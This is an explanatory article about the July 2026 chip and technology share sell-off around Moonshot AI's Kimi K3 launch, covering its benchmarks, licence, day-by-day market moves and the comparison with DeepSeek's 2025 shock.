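# The July 2026 technology stock sell-off after Kimi K3's launch, and the comparison with DeepSeek

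## DeepSeek's 2025 shock and the launch of Kimi K3

In July 2026, shares of chip makers and other technology companies fell in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea in the days around the launch of Kimi K3, an artificial intelligence model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. K3 is an open-weight model, which means that anyone may download its parameters (the numbers a model learns in training and uses to compute its output) and run it on their own machines under the terms of a licence. It scored close to the best American models, whose developers do not release the parameters.

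On 27 January 2025, the chip designer Nvidia lost more market value in one day than any American company had before, because investors were alarmed by models from another Chinese company, DeepSeek. Gordon (2026) compared the two episodes the day after K3's launch in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, writing that the new model seemed to have rattled investors and worsened a chip sell-off already under way.

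### How money moves through the AI industry

Model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot sell access to their models. They charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, and quote prices per million tokens read or written. Training a model takes thousands of processors, and serving it to customers takes many more. Most American developers rent these processors from the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet.

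The hyperscalers buy most of their AI processors from Nvidia, which designs the chips and pays Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company to make them. Each processor sits beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips that supplies data fast enough to keep the processor running. Nearly all HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung Electronics in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

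Hyperscalers' spending on data centres and the chips in them is capital expenditure, or capex, money spent on assets that last several years. Nvidia records its chip sales as revenue straight away, while the hyperscalers earn the money back slowly by renting the chips out. Sales at Nvidia and the memory makers therefore depend on how much AI demand a handful of very large buyers expect some years ahead, and investors in Nvidia have to guess what those buyers expect. By 2025 they had bought AI shares on the expectation that capex would keep rising for years. News that lowers the expected path of capex can cut a share price sharply in a day, even if nobody has cancelled an order.

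That expectation rested on the view that more computing power produces better models, so the companies that spend the most stay ahead and can charge enough to cover their spending. Gordon describes part of this view, that US firms can keep a long lead by outspending Chinese rivals on computing power, as the conventional wisdom. The progress of Chinese developers is a test of this view because US export controls have restricted their access to the most advanced chips since October 2022. If their models come close to the American ones anyway, US companies may be spending more than they need to, or their spending may give them a shorter lead than investors had assumed.

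The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (SOX) tracks large US-listed chip companies, and the KOSPI is South Korea's main share index. In January 2025 the KOSPI was on the fringes of the AI rally, according to Financial News' *DeepSeek shock?* (2026), but by July 2026 Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix made up half of its value.

### DeepSeek and the $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers.

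DeepSeek made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to the base version of V3. In this method, the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first attempt, R1-Zero, which reasoned well but produced text that was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the company first trained the base model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning. It then trained the model further on a mixture of reasoning and other material, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning aimed at helpfulness and harmlessness.

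The famous cost figure is for V3, the earlier of the two models. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the hours of processor time on H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia adapted for China under the export controls.

| Stage of training | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
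| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $5.6 million is an estimate of what it would have cost to rent the GPUs for one training run. DeepSeek says it owns the cluster of 2,048 H800s it used, and the estimate excludes the cost of building that cluster. The estimate also excludes salaries, the experiments that led to the design, and the reinforcement learning that later turned V3 into R1. Anyone who compared the $5.6 million with a hyperscaler's annual capital expenditure was comparing two months' rent on some GPUs with the cost of entire data centres.

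*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people doubted DeepSeek's numbers, and gives a fairer comparison between single training runs. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower quality, took 30.84 million GPU hours on the better H100 chip, about eleven times as many as DeepSeek's model.

Most of that gap follows from the design. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model: it has 671 billion parameters in all, but they sit in separate blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them, about 37 billion parameters' worth. Llama uses all 405 billion for every token. The arithmetic in a training run grows roughly as

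operations ≈ 6 × (parameters used per token) × (tokens in training)

and the two models trained on similar amounts of text, about 15 trillion tokens. One would expect V3 to need around a eleventh of Llama's computation (37 against 405), which is what DeepSeek reported.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches the same conclusion with a more careful calculation. Applied to V3's dimensions, its formulas give 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to DeepSeek's reported 2.8 million. Its dollar figure is lower, at $2.9 million, because it assumes cheaper computing. The paper concludes that DeepSeek's architecture does not evade the known scaling laws. This check cannot show how many other runs DeepSeek paid for, but it makes the published hours believable and suggests that V3 was a well-engineered model on the existing cost curve rather than a breakthrough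 that made large computers unnecessary.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying in 2024 that "Money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips. His comments did not suggest that the company needed fewer chips.

Nvidia's shares still fell 16.97% on Monday 27 January 2025, losing $589 billion of market value, according to Financial News. That implies the company was worth roughly $3.5 trillion the Friday before. The timing is a little odd, because DeepSeek had published the V3 cost table a month earlier and released R1 a week earlier. By that Monday, more investors had heard of DeepSeek, and their view of what a cheap, capable Chinese model implied for future chip orders had changed.

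### The phrase "DeepSeek moment"

The episode gave rise to the phrase "DeepSeek moment", which in its narrow sense means the market shock of 27 January 2025. People soon used it more loosely for any Chinese release that upset assumptions about what AI costs or who leads in it, whether or not share prices moved.

Moonshot was an early beneficiary. In November 2025 it released Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model with open weights. Moonshot reported that the model scored 44.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 difficult questions across many subjects, compared with 41.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, asked on X, "Is this another DeepSeek moment?" He also asked whether to expect one every couple of months, according to The Star's *Why new model of China's Moonshot AI stirs 'DeepSeek moment' debate*.

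CNBC reported, from an unnamed source, that K2 Thinking had cost $4.6 million to train, a low figure like DeepSeek's. Moonshot did not comment, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces on his weblog CNBC's caveat that it could not verify either number. Like DeepSeek's model in January 2025, K2 Thinking was an open Chinese model with a high score and a tiny reported training cost of uncertain meaning, but its release lacked the drama. RADII's *Beijing-Based Moonshot AI Just Left DeepSeek in the Dust With New Launch* told readers who expected a similar shockwave that they might feel underwhelmed, and treated small-budget Chinese releases as by now routine.

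In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4, the long-awaited successor to V3. It performed near the frontier, was priced at $0.87 per million output tokens and could run on processors from the Chinese company Huawei. This seemed worse for Nvidia than V3, which ran on Nvidia chips. Yet V4 did not shock markets as much as V3 had, Gordon writes. A plausible reason is that investors had already seen several cheap Chinese models that were nearly as good as the leading ones, and had come to expect them.

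Many of them had not absorbed the idea that a Chinese model could match the best. The usual estimate put Chinese developers at least six months behind. Z.ai, another Beijing start-up, had already cast doubt on that estimate in June 2026 when it released GLM-5.2, which scored near the top American models on some tests. Even so, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among those who did not expect a Chinese model to approach the best American ones for another six months, by Gordon's account, and Elon Musk had suggested the first quarter of 2027.

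### The launch of Kimi K3

Moonshot, a company founded in 2023 whose backers include Alibaba and Tencent, announced K3 on 16 July 2026, the day before President Xi Jinping opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the largest with open weights so far, that can take in a million tokens at once. K3 was available immediately through Moonshot's apps and paid service, at a high price for a Chinese model but a low one compared with its American rivals. Moonshot was to release the weights by 27 July.

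K3 is a mixture-of-experts model like V3, but much larger and sparser. Each token goes through 16 of 896 experts. According to the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), the model uses 104 billion parameters at any moment, under 4% of the total. The report also states that the new design and training recipe give K3 about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2, the previous generation. This means Moonshot gets more capability from a given amount of computing.

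The launch post doesn't give a training cost. Two days later, O'Brien (2026) pointed out in *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own* DeepSeek moment that Moonshot hadn't disclosed what hardware it used either. The lack of a cost figure is the clearest difference from 2025, when one small dollar figure caused much of the alarm. Financial News similarly says that DeepSeek's shock came from its low cost, while K3 drew attention because it challenged the Americans on performance.

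#### How good the model was

The most widely shared result on launch day came from Arena, a platform that shows people two anonymous models' answers to the same request, asks which they prefer, and turns the votes into a rating. K3 debuted in first place on Arena's Frontend Code leaderboard, which covers building web pages and interfaces, where Moonshot's previous model had ranked eighteenth. K3 had 1,679 points and won 76% of its pairings, compared with 63% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 58% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Latent Space's *Kimi K3 2.8T-A50B* (2026).

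Front-end coding is one skill, and it is judged partly on appearance. K3 ranked ninth on Arena's general text board. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, nonetheless said that K3 "may be the single biggest release of the year", and the headlines focused on its first place in front-end coding.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines many tests into one index, gave K3 a score of 57. Fable 5 scored 60, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 at its "Max" effort setting and 58 at "X-High". Reports that rank K3 fourth in the world count both GPT-5.6 Sol entries; it ranks third when each model is counted once. K3 scored 13 points higher than its predecessor, Kimi K2.6, and about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which were just below the leading American models. On the firm's test of factual knowledge, K3 answered 46% of questions correctly, compared with 33% for K2.6, but its hallucination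 rate was also higher, at 51% compared with 39%.

A third evaluator, Vals AI, ranked K3 second, behind Fable 5 and ahead of Sol, according to *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Moonshot's own comparison shows the same closeness, and how much the order depends on the task. These scores are a selection from the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, which accompanied the weights:

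| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| SWE-Marathon (very long software tasks) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work, as a rating) | 1686 | 1747 | 1736 |

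K3 beat Fable 5 on SWE-Marathon, but Fable 5 hit what Moonshot calls fallbacks on 35% of the tasks, which the company concedes may have lowered Fable 5's score. K3 also came out just ahead on ProgramBench, another coding test, but Ofir Press, one of the test's creators, objected that Moonshot had averaged how much of each program worked instead of counting the programs that worked completely.

Moonshot was fairly restrained in its launch post. It wrote that K3's overall performance "still trails the most powerful proprietary models", naming Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and listed "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with those two models as one of K3's limitations. It also warned that K3 might make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions were unclear.

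Some of the restraint in Moonshot's launch post was missing from the coverage that reached investors. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, reported Moonshot's claim that K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5 and "substantially outperformed" GPT-5.6 Sol. Those words are in the launch post, but they describe a single exercise of four tasks, in which the models tried to speed up kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. A reader of the news story would have thought that Moonshot ranked K3 above OpenAI's best model, when the company had ranked it below.

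#### What "open" meant, and when

For the first eleven days, nobody outside Moonshot and its partners could check much of this by running the model. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted this on launch day and added that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might overstate how reliably K3 would do real work. Investors who sold in mid-July were therefore reacting to a hosted service, some early rankings and a promise to release the weights.

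Moonshot published the weights and technical report on 27 July, as promised. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, described the licence as a modified version of MIT's, one of the most permissive in software. K3's licence is stricter than MIT's. Willison quotes a clause requiring any company that sells access to models, and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months, to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Because of this restriction, K3 is "open-weight" rather than "open-source". The files also come to 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends running them on systems of 64 or more AI processors, so many people who can download K3 lack the hardware to run it.

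The strongest evidence for the hour of the launch is Arena's X post announcing the front-end result, which the forum user allende2001 copied with its link. The ID number of an X post encodes its time of creation, which for this one was 18:33 UTC on 16 July. That was 2:33 p.m. in New York and, on 17 July, 2:33 a.m. in Beijing and 3:33 a.m. in Seoul. K3 must have been available somewhat earlier, since Arena's users had already voted on it. The time difference probably explains why Reuters, writing from Beijing, dated the launch to the 17th. New York had almost an hour and a half of Thursday trading left when Arena posted. Tokyo and Taipei could first respond on Friday morning, and Seoul on Monday 20 July, because its exchange was closed on Friday for Constitution Day.

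## Which shares fell, where and when

Chip shares were already falling when K3 came out. The SOX index of chip companies fell on Wednesday 15 July, Thursday 16 July and Friday 17 July, and Asian markets had closed on Thursday before news of the launch spread.

The table gives closing moves in per cent, dated by each exchange's own calendar. A cell is empty where there is no closing figure.

| | Thu 16 July | Fri 17 July | Mon 20 July | Tue 21 July |
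|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | | |
| SOX | −4.3 | −1.6 | rose | +5.2 |
| Nasdaq 100 | | −1.5 | about 0 | +1.9 |
| S&P 500 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.2 | +0.9 |
| Nvidia | −2.4 | −2.2 | | +2.0 |
| Micron | −5.6 | −0.5 | | +12.2 |
| Alphabet | −4.5 | −3.2 | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| **South Korea** | | | | |
| KOSPI | −6.4 | closed | −4.5 | +3.6 |
| SK Hynix | −11.5 | closed | −4.2 | |
| Samsung Electronics | −8.8 | closed | −4.3 | |
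| **Japan and Taiwan** | | | | |
| Nikkei 225 | −2.8 | −4.0 | closed | |
| SoftBank | | −9.0 | closed | |
| TAIEX (Taiwan's main index) | | −6.5 | | |
| TSMC, in Taipei | +1.2 | −7.3 | | |
| **Hong Kong** | | | | |
| Z.ai | | −28 | −19.6 | |
| MiniMax | | −16 | −11.8 | |

### Thursday 16 July

The KOSPI closed at 6,820.60 on Thursday, down 6.37%, after falling as much as 7.6% during the day. SK Hynix lost 11.53% and Samsung Electronics 8.77%. At 9:10 a.m. the exchange imposed a "sidecar", a brief halt to computer-driven orders triggered by a sharp move in index futures. It was the main market's nineteenth sell-side sidecar that year. Foreign investors and Korean institutions together sold a net 2.8 trillion won (about $1.9 billion) of shares, and Korean individuals bought nearly all of them.

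None of this can have been a reaction to K3. Lee (2026), in *KOSPI tumbles back below 7,000 in 'Black Thursday' rout*, reported the close at 4:21 p.m. Seoul time, about eleven hours before Arena posted K3's front-end result. The article attributes the fall to delays to American data-centre projects, a share sale by the Chinese memory maker CXMT and profit-taking after the previous day's jump.

The Seoul exchange was closed on Friday 17 July, but some reports have dated Thursday's fall of more than 6% to that day and counted it as part of the K3 shock. The mistake is easy to make because Thursday's close remained the latest Korean figure over the long weekend. *Will KOSPI Face a 'Black Monday'?* (2026), Financial News' Monday morning account of the "free AI shock", includes a photograph of the board showing the 6.37% loss, although the caption gives the right date and the text explains that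 Korea missed Friday's selling.

Elsewhere in Asia on Thursday, before the launch, Tokyo fell 2.8% and Shanghai 1.8%, while Hong Kong's Hang Seng index rose 1.3%, according to the Associated Press's closing report, carried by AsiaOne as *Slumping AI stocks drag down markets around the world* (2026). Alibaba, which backs Moonshot, was among the gainers in Hong Kong. The Associated Press attributes its rise not to K3 but to Chinese regulators' recent approval of Apple Intelligence, Apple's AI software, which was to use Alibaba's Qwen model.

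New York's losses are harder to divide into before and after K3. The SOX fell 4.3% on Thursday, and some of the selling after Arena's post that afternoon may have been a response to the model. It cannot have been a prominent one, because three closing reports on the session don't mention K3. *Wall Street ends lower as chip weakness offsets solid earnings, economic data* (2026), a Reuters story that The Straits Times put online two hours after the close, discusses the high expectations built into chip shares, TSMC's results and the Iran war. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as chip stocks sink on AI spending concerns* (2026) attributes a wider fall among the largest technology companies to reports that Alphabet had delayed its Gemini 3.5 Pro model. Alphabet fell nearly 4.5%, and Amazon and Meta fell too.

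The S&P 500 fell 0.5% on Thursday even though nearly three-quarters of its companies rose, because chip shares made up so much of the index. Paul Nolte, a strategist quoted by Reuters, estimated that they had grown from 8% of its value to more than 20% in three or four years. Memory and storage companies did worst, with Sandisk falling 12.6%, Western Digital 9.2% and Micron 5.6%. Nvidia lost 2.4%.

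### Friday 17 July

Friday, the first full day of trading after K3's launch, began with losses in Asia. Taiwan's TAIEX fell 6.5%, the Nikkei 4.0% and the Shanghai Composite 3%. TSMC fell 7.3% in Taipei, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). SoftBank, which investors often treat as a stand-in for the unlisted OpenAI, fell 9.0% in Tokyo, according to Gordon.

These falls fit the K3 story best, but investors in those sessions were also reacting to overnight events in New York, including the 4.3% drop in the SOX. TSMC's case is more complicated still because it had also just reported results. Its shares rose 1.2% in Taipei on Thursday, before it reported a 77% rise in quarterly profit and announced higher capital expenditure than it had forecast. ABC News' *What to know about the AI chip stock selloff* (2026) says the results came out on Thursday afternoon. Taipei stops trading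 at 1:30 p.m., so Friday was probably the first chance for investors there to act on the results as well as on K3. TSMC's American-listed shares had already fallen 2.3% on Thursday.

The steepest falls of the day were among Moonshot's Chinese competitors. Z.ai dropped 28% in Hong Kong, its worst day since listing, and MiniMax, another model developer, dropped 16%. Bloomberg's *China's Moonshot unveils AI model, fuelling tech rout* reports both falls as part of a broader sell-off of Asian technology shares. But the Shanghai market lost 3%, and a general loss of confidence in technology doesn't easily explain a 28% loss at a company whose main product had just been overtaken by K3.

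In New York the SOX fell another 1.63%, leaving it more than 20% below its late-June record, which meets the usual definition of a bear market. The Nasdaq 100 fell 1.49% to a five-week low, according to Barchart's *Stocks finish sharply lower as tech stocks slump*. Nvidia closed down 2.2%, after Apple briefly overtook it as the most valuable American company. AMD, Broadcom and Intel also closed lower, and Applied Materials, which makes chip-making equipment, fell 5.6%. Alphabet and Meta, both large buyers of chips, fell 3.2% and 2.7%.

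Friday's selling in New York was broader than Thursday's and less concentrated in chips. On Thursday the SOX trailed the S&P 500 by almost four percentage points, and eight of the S&P 500's eleven sectors rose. On Friday the gap was about 0.6 points and only the energy sector rose, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market* (2026). Oil prices jumped as the United States widened its air strikes on Iran, and Netflix fell 7.3% on a weak forecast. Chip shares lagged the market less after K3's launch than before it, whereas one would expect them to lag more if K3 had hit American chip makers in particular.

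Stories published before the market closed mostly reported smaller losses than the closing figures. Gordon's article, posted at 2:15 p.m., reported Nvidia down 1.2% and the Nasdaq 100 down 1.0%. At 3:34 p.m., ABC News reported Nvidia down 1.4% and Micron up 3.5%. Micron was especially erratic and closed down 0.5%. Xinhua described a partial recovery in chip shares late in the afternoon, which may be true of the sector, but Nvidia and Micron both closed below the levels ABC reported.

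### Monday 20 July

Seoul reopened on Monday with two sessions' worth of American losses to catch up on, along with K3 and the weekend's news from the Gulf. The KOSPI opened 2.6% lower and kept falling, and the exchange triggered its twentieth sell-side sidecar of the year at 11:21 a.m. Many accounts of the day use figures from the early afternoon, which differ a little from the close:

| | 1:16 p.m. | Close | Closing level |
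|---|---|---|---|
| KOSPI | −4.75% | −4.46% | 6,516.27 |
| Samsung Electronics | −5.20% | −4.31% | 244,000 won |
| SK Hynix | −4.45% | −4.23% | 1,764,000 won |

The afternoon figures are from Financial News, and the closing ones are from Lee (2026), *KOSPI falls toward 6,500 as chip sentiment remains weak*. Lee's article does name K3, and says that a Chinese model close to the best from OpenAI and Anthropic raised doubts about whether the hyperscalers' capital expenditure was justified. It gives equal weight to the Iran conflict, in which the United States had just reported military casualties, and to the higher oil prices that followed.

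The 4.46% fall in Seoul's index would be large for most stock markets, but the index had fallen further on separate days in the couple of weeks before the launch, by 8.9%, 7.8% and 5.3%.

Monday's fall was also odd for a shock about AI chips, because Samsung and SK Hynix, which made up half of the KOSPI, both fell slightly less than the index. The other half must therefore have fallen by about 4.6%. By the same calculation, on Thursday, before K3, the two chip makers fell by roughly 10% and everything else by under 3%. The Kosdaq, Korea's index of smaller companies, lost 5.33% on Monday, more than it had lost on Thursday. Investors seem to have been selling Korean shares in general, which the war and the oil price would explain at least as well as a new language model would.

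Korean institutions were the main sellers on Monday, at 919 billion won. Foreign investors bought a net 515 billion won of Korean shares that day, after selling a net 1.44 trillion won on Thursday.

In Hong Kong the rivals kept falling. By 4 p.m. Z.ai, which also goes by its Chinese name Zhipu, had lost another 19.56% and MiniMax another 11.83%, according to The Standard (2026). Hong Kong's main session ends at four, with a short closing auction afterwards, so these should be very near the official close. Combining the two days,

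Z.ai: 0.72 × 0.804 ≈ 0.58, a loss of about 42%

MiniMax: 0.84 × 0.882 ≈ 0.74, a loss of about 26%

Z.ai lost more over two sessions than any other share in this record. Unlike the American chip makers, the two Chinese developers also fell sharply on a day when the chip sector was recovering.

That recovery started in New York later on Monday. At midday the Nasdaq 100 was up 0.4%, led by chip makers, and Benzinga's *Chip Rebound Lifts Nasdaq 100, Micron Rallies 5%* (2026) described renewed enthusiasm for AI hardware. The wider gains faded in the afternoon, and the Nasdaq 100 closed roughly where it began while the S&P 500 lost 0.2%. The SOX kept some of its gain. The hyperscalers did well, with Microsoft up 2.21% and Alphabet up 1.36%, according to Trading Economics' *US Stocks Start Week Higher* (2026).

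### Tuesday 21 July

The rebound reached Seoul on Tuesday, when the KOSPI rose 231.68 points, or 3.6%, enough to trigger a sidecar on the buying side. 김 (2026), in *[마감시황] 반도체 반등에 코스피 3.6% 급등…6700선 회복*, attributed the rise to the recovery in American chip shares and better sentiment. Adding the gain to Monday's close puts the index at about 6,748. The last Korean close before K3 was 6,820.60, so the KOSPI was down about 1.1% after two sessions of trading on the news. It was down 7.4% from Wednesday 15 July, before the earlier sell-off that was unrelated to K3.

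Chip stocks then rallied much more strongly in New York. Reuters' *Wall St ends higher on chip stocks recovery; earnings in focus* (2026) reported that the SOX gained 5.2%, its second rise in a row. Micron rose 12.2%, Sandisk 14.3%, AMD 8.1% and Intel 8.6%. Trading Economics' *US Stocks Advance on Chipmaker Rally* (2026) attributed the rally to strong export figures from Taiwan and South Korea, and said that Nvidia, up 2%, had announced that its latest chips were reaching customers. Intel also rose because of its plan to cut jobs. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) noted that this rally, unlike Monday's, lasted into the close.

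Putting the daily moves together shows how far the SOX had come back. Leaving out Monday's gain, the index stood on Tuesday evening at

0.957 × 0.984 × 1.052 ≈ 0.99

of its level at the close on Wednesday 15 July. Monday's rise can only have improved on that. So within three full sessions of K3's launch, American chip shares as a group were at most 1% below where they had been the day before it.

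Alphabet was an exception. It fell 1.6% on Tuesday, to almost 8% below its level on the Wednesday before the launch. More than half of that loss came on Thursday, when investors reacted to the delay of Alphabet's own model.

### How the news reports described the link

Most reports on Friday's session said that K3 had worsened an existing sell-off, and hardly any said that it alone had caused the sell-off. An Associated Press report carried by Newsday said the model "further shook markets" and drew the comparison with DeepSeek. In *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, Ji and Pedone wrote for MarketWatch that the release "added further fuel". Benzinga's *Tech Rout Deepens on China's AI Shock, Crude Rises to $81* went further, saying that investors were "fleeing the AI hardware trade" after the launch and that K3 had strengthened the case that cheap open models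 would limit what the hyperscalers could earn on their spending. But it also described Friday as the third day of losses in a row.

Other outlets gave K3 little or no role in the sell-off. Xinhua mentioned the launch right after reporting that chips had entered a bear market, but did not say that the launch had caused it. ABC News did not mention K3 in its Friday explainer on the chip sell-off, which cited profit-taking, doubts about the returns on AI spending and the prospect of higher interest rates. Reuters' closing report for the day, which CNA carried as *Wall St ends lower for the day and week* (2026), quoted Ryan Detrick of the investment firm Carson Group: "It's like the market has chip fatigue".

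Some of the coverage over the following weekend made a stronger causal claim. InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Wall Street Journal article, says that K3 provoked the sell-off of American technology shares and gives the chip index's loss for the week as about 10%. Because the two statements appear close together, a reader could easily take the 10% as the loss caused by K3.

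The SOX fell by ten percentage points over the week. Thursday's and Friday's falls compound to about 5.9%, so the index had already lost a little over four points by Wednesday's close. It lost about four more on Thursday, mostly in the hours before Arena's post if the selling was fairly evenly spread, and about one and a half on Friday, the only full American session that week in which everyone could have known about K3.

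## What sellers feared and why others disagreed

Some investors who sold in July believed K3 had weakened the case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. Others thought the sellers had misunderstood the model. Still others thought chip shares had risen too far and would have fallen even without K3's launch.

### Pricing power and the cost of data centres

The alarm begins with K3's test scores and ends with Nvidia's order book, with several steps in between:

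1. K3 does much of the work that customers pay for nearly as well as the best American models, at a lower price.
2. Customers can switch to it, or threaten to, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google must cut their prices or lose business.
3. AI services then bring in less money than the hyperscalers counted on when they planned their data centres.
4. The hyperscalers cannot recover what they have spent, so they cut capex, or their lenders force them to.
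5. Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers receive fewer orders.

An investor could sell on this reasoning without thinking a collapse in capex was likely. Suppose a collapse would halve Nvidia's value, and K3 raised the investor's estimate of its probability from 10% to 14%. The investor should then value Nvidia about 2% lower, close to what the shares lost on the Friday after the launch.

Mark Malek, chief investment officer of the brokerage Siebert Financial, told Ji and Pedone that once Moonshot released the weights, "anyone, anywhere, can download it and build on top of it for free". In *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026), he said that investors in Tokyo and Taipei had been "pricing in doubt about whether AI capex will ever pay off". He argued that each free model near the frontier weakens the assumption that this spending will pay off, whichever country the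 model comes from. So there is reason for alarm even if K3 wins few customers, because another free model will follow.

Steve Hou, head of research at the data company Silicon Data, expected open models that catch up to put "pricing pressure on the frontier labs". Hou thought K3 could do more damage than DeepSeek had because "We've built a whole lot more". Investors were already uneasy about rising capital spending and about circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer who then spends the money on the supplier's products.

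Hyperscalers' spending had grown. Fortune (2026) reported on 28 July that the credit-rating agency Moody's expected the six largest hyperscalers to spend about $785 billion in 2026 and close to $1 trillion in 2027. Moody's described the ultimate return as "unclear". If the assets they buy last five years on average, the 2026 spending alone will add about $157 billion a year to their costs, regardless of token prices.

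Analysts expected the hyperscalers' free cash flow, the cash left over after capex, to more than double over the coming years. In *A Slower AI Payoff Would Be Everyone's Problem*, Torsten Slok (2026), chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned that this could prove too optimistic if Chinese models kept gaining and token prices kept falling. Revenue would slip, but the hyperscalers would still have to pay for data centres on schedule. Shares in the seven largest technology companies would drop, and because those companies make up so much of the indices, the losses would spread to chips, power and the S&P 500 as a whole. The hyperscalers would borrow more, and rating agencies might downgrade them. Slok called AI "the one thing holding up both the economy and markets", so a slow payoff could tip the economy into recession.

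Slok published this warning on 9 July, a week before K3 came out. The Next Web's *A Chinese open-source model just triggered another AI selloff* cites it without the date, so a reader could easily mistake it for a verdict on K3. The warning was a conditional forecast, and Slok put no probability on it. K3 was relevant because it looked like another step towards the conditions he had described.

In *The Market Is Asking Questions* (29 July 2026), Slok added that capex could fall even if the hyperscalers stay keen on AI. As they fund more of their data centres with debt, lenders charge higher interest, until the next data centre would no longer earn enough to cover the interest.

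Sunil Tirumalai, who heads strategy for Asian and emerging-market shares at the bank UBS, summed up the alarm by asking, "what happens if Chinese AI models become much better - and much cheaper?" According to The Korea Times' *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (2026), he thought Chinese models were winning users abroad because they were "good enough" for many everyday tasks at a fraction of the price. This makes the alarm easier to defend, since a model can take routine work from Fable 5 without being as capable.

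But Tirumalai rejected the alarm's conclusion about hardware. In the UBS note, the total demand for computing is

computing per task × number of tasks

and although efficient models reduce the computing per task, cheap and capable ones may increase the number of tasks by more. Tirumalai compared this with mobile networks. Each generation made data much cheaper to send, and people responded by streaming video and playing games, so they used far more of it.

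Some sellers expected fewer chip orders for a reason that depends less on developers' profits. InternetUA explains that Chinese developers usually design their models to need less computing, partly because of the export controls. If customers move to such models, the world may need fewer processors. This was the main fear about DeepSeek in 2025, and it makes sense for K3 only if K3 needs little hardware. The fear about pricing power doesn't depend on this, because a model that needs racks of Nvidia processors can still undercut OpenAI's prices.

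### Export controls and the American lead

Investors also worried that export controls and heavier spending might not keep American companies ahead. In *Why Moonshot's Kimi Is a Solvable Problem*, a note from the research firm Fundstrat, Fung (2026) reported that on Friday investors feared the controls were not holding China back and therefore doubted the competitive advantage of Nvidia and Micron.

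Buyers pay a great deal for Nvidia's processors partly because they believe nobody can build a leading model without them. If Moonshot had managed with fewer or worse chips under export controls, American developers might be overpaying for theirs, and Nvidia might have to charge less, which could lower its share price.

Several observers thought the lead had become very short. Shen, in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, put it at "a matter of weeks". Morgan Stanley called K3 an "all-round catch-up" in scale, performance and pricing, according to The Korea Times. The research firm Bernstein thought the leading Chinese developers could continue to keep pace.

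Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, gave Gordon an example from outside Moonshot. In June, the food-delivery company Meituan had released the 1.6-trillion-parameter model LongCat 2.0 and revealed that it had trained the model entirely on Chinese-made chips. Triolo said this would have been "inconceivable in October 2022", when the controls began. Investors persuaded by this example had a reason to buy shares in Chinese hardware companies as well as sell shares in American ones. Shares in Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corp., a large Chinese chip maker, rose as much as 5.4% in Shanghai on the Monday after the launch.

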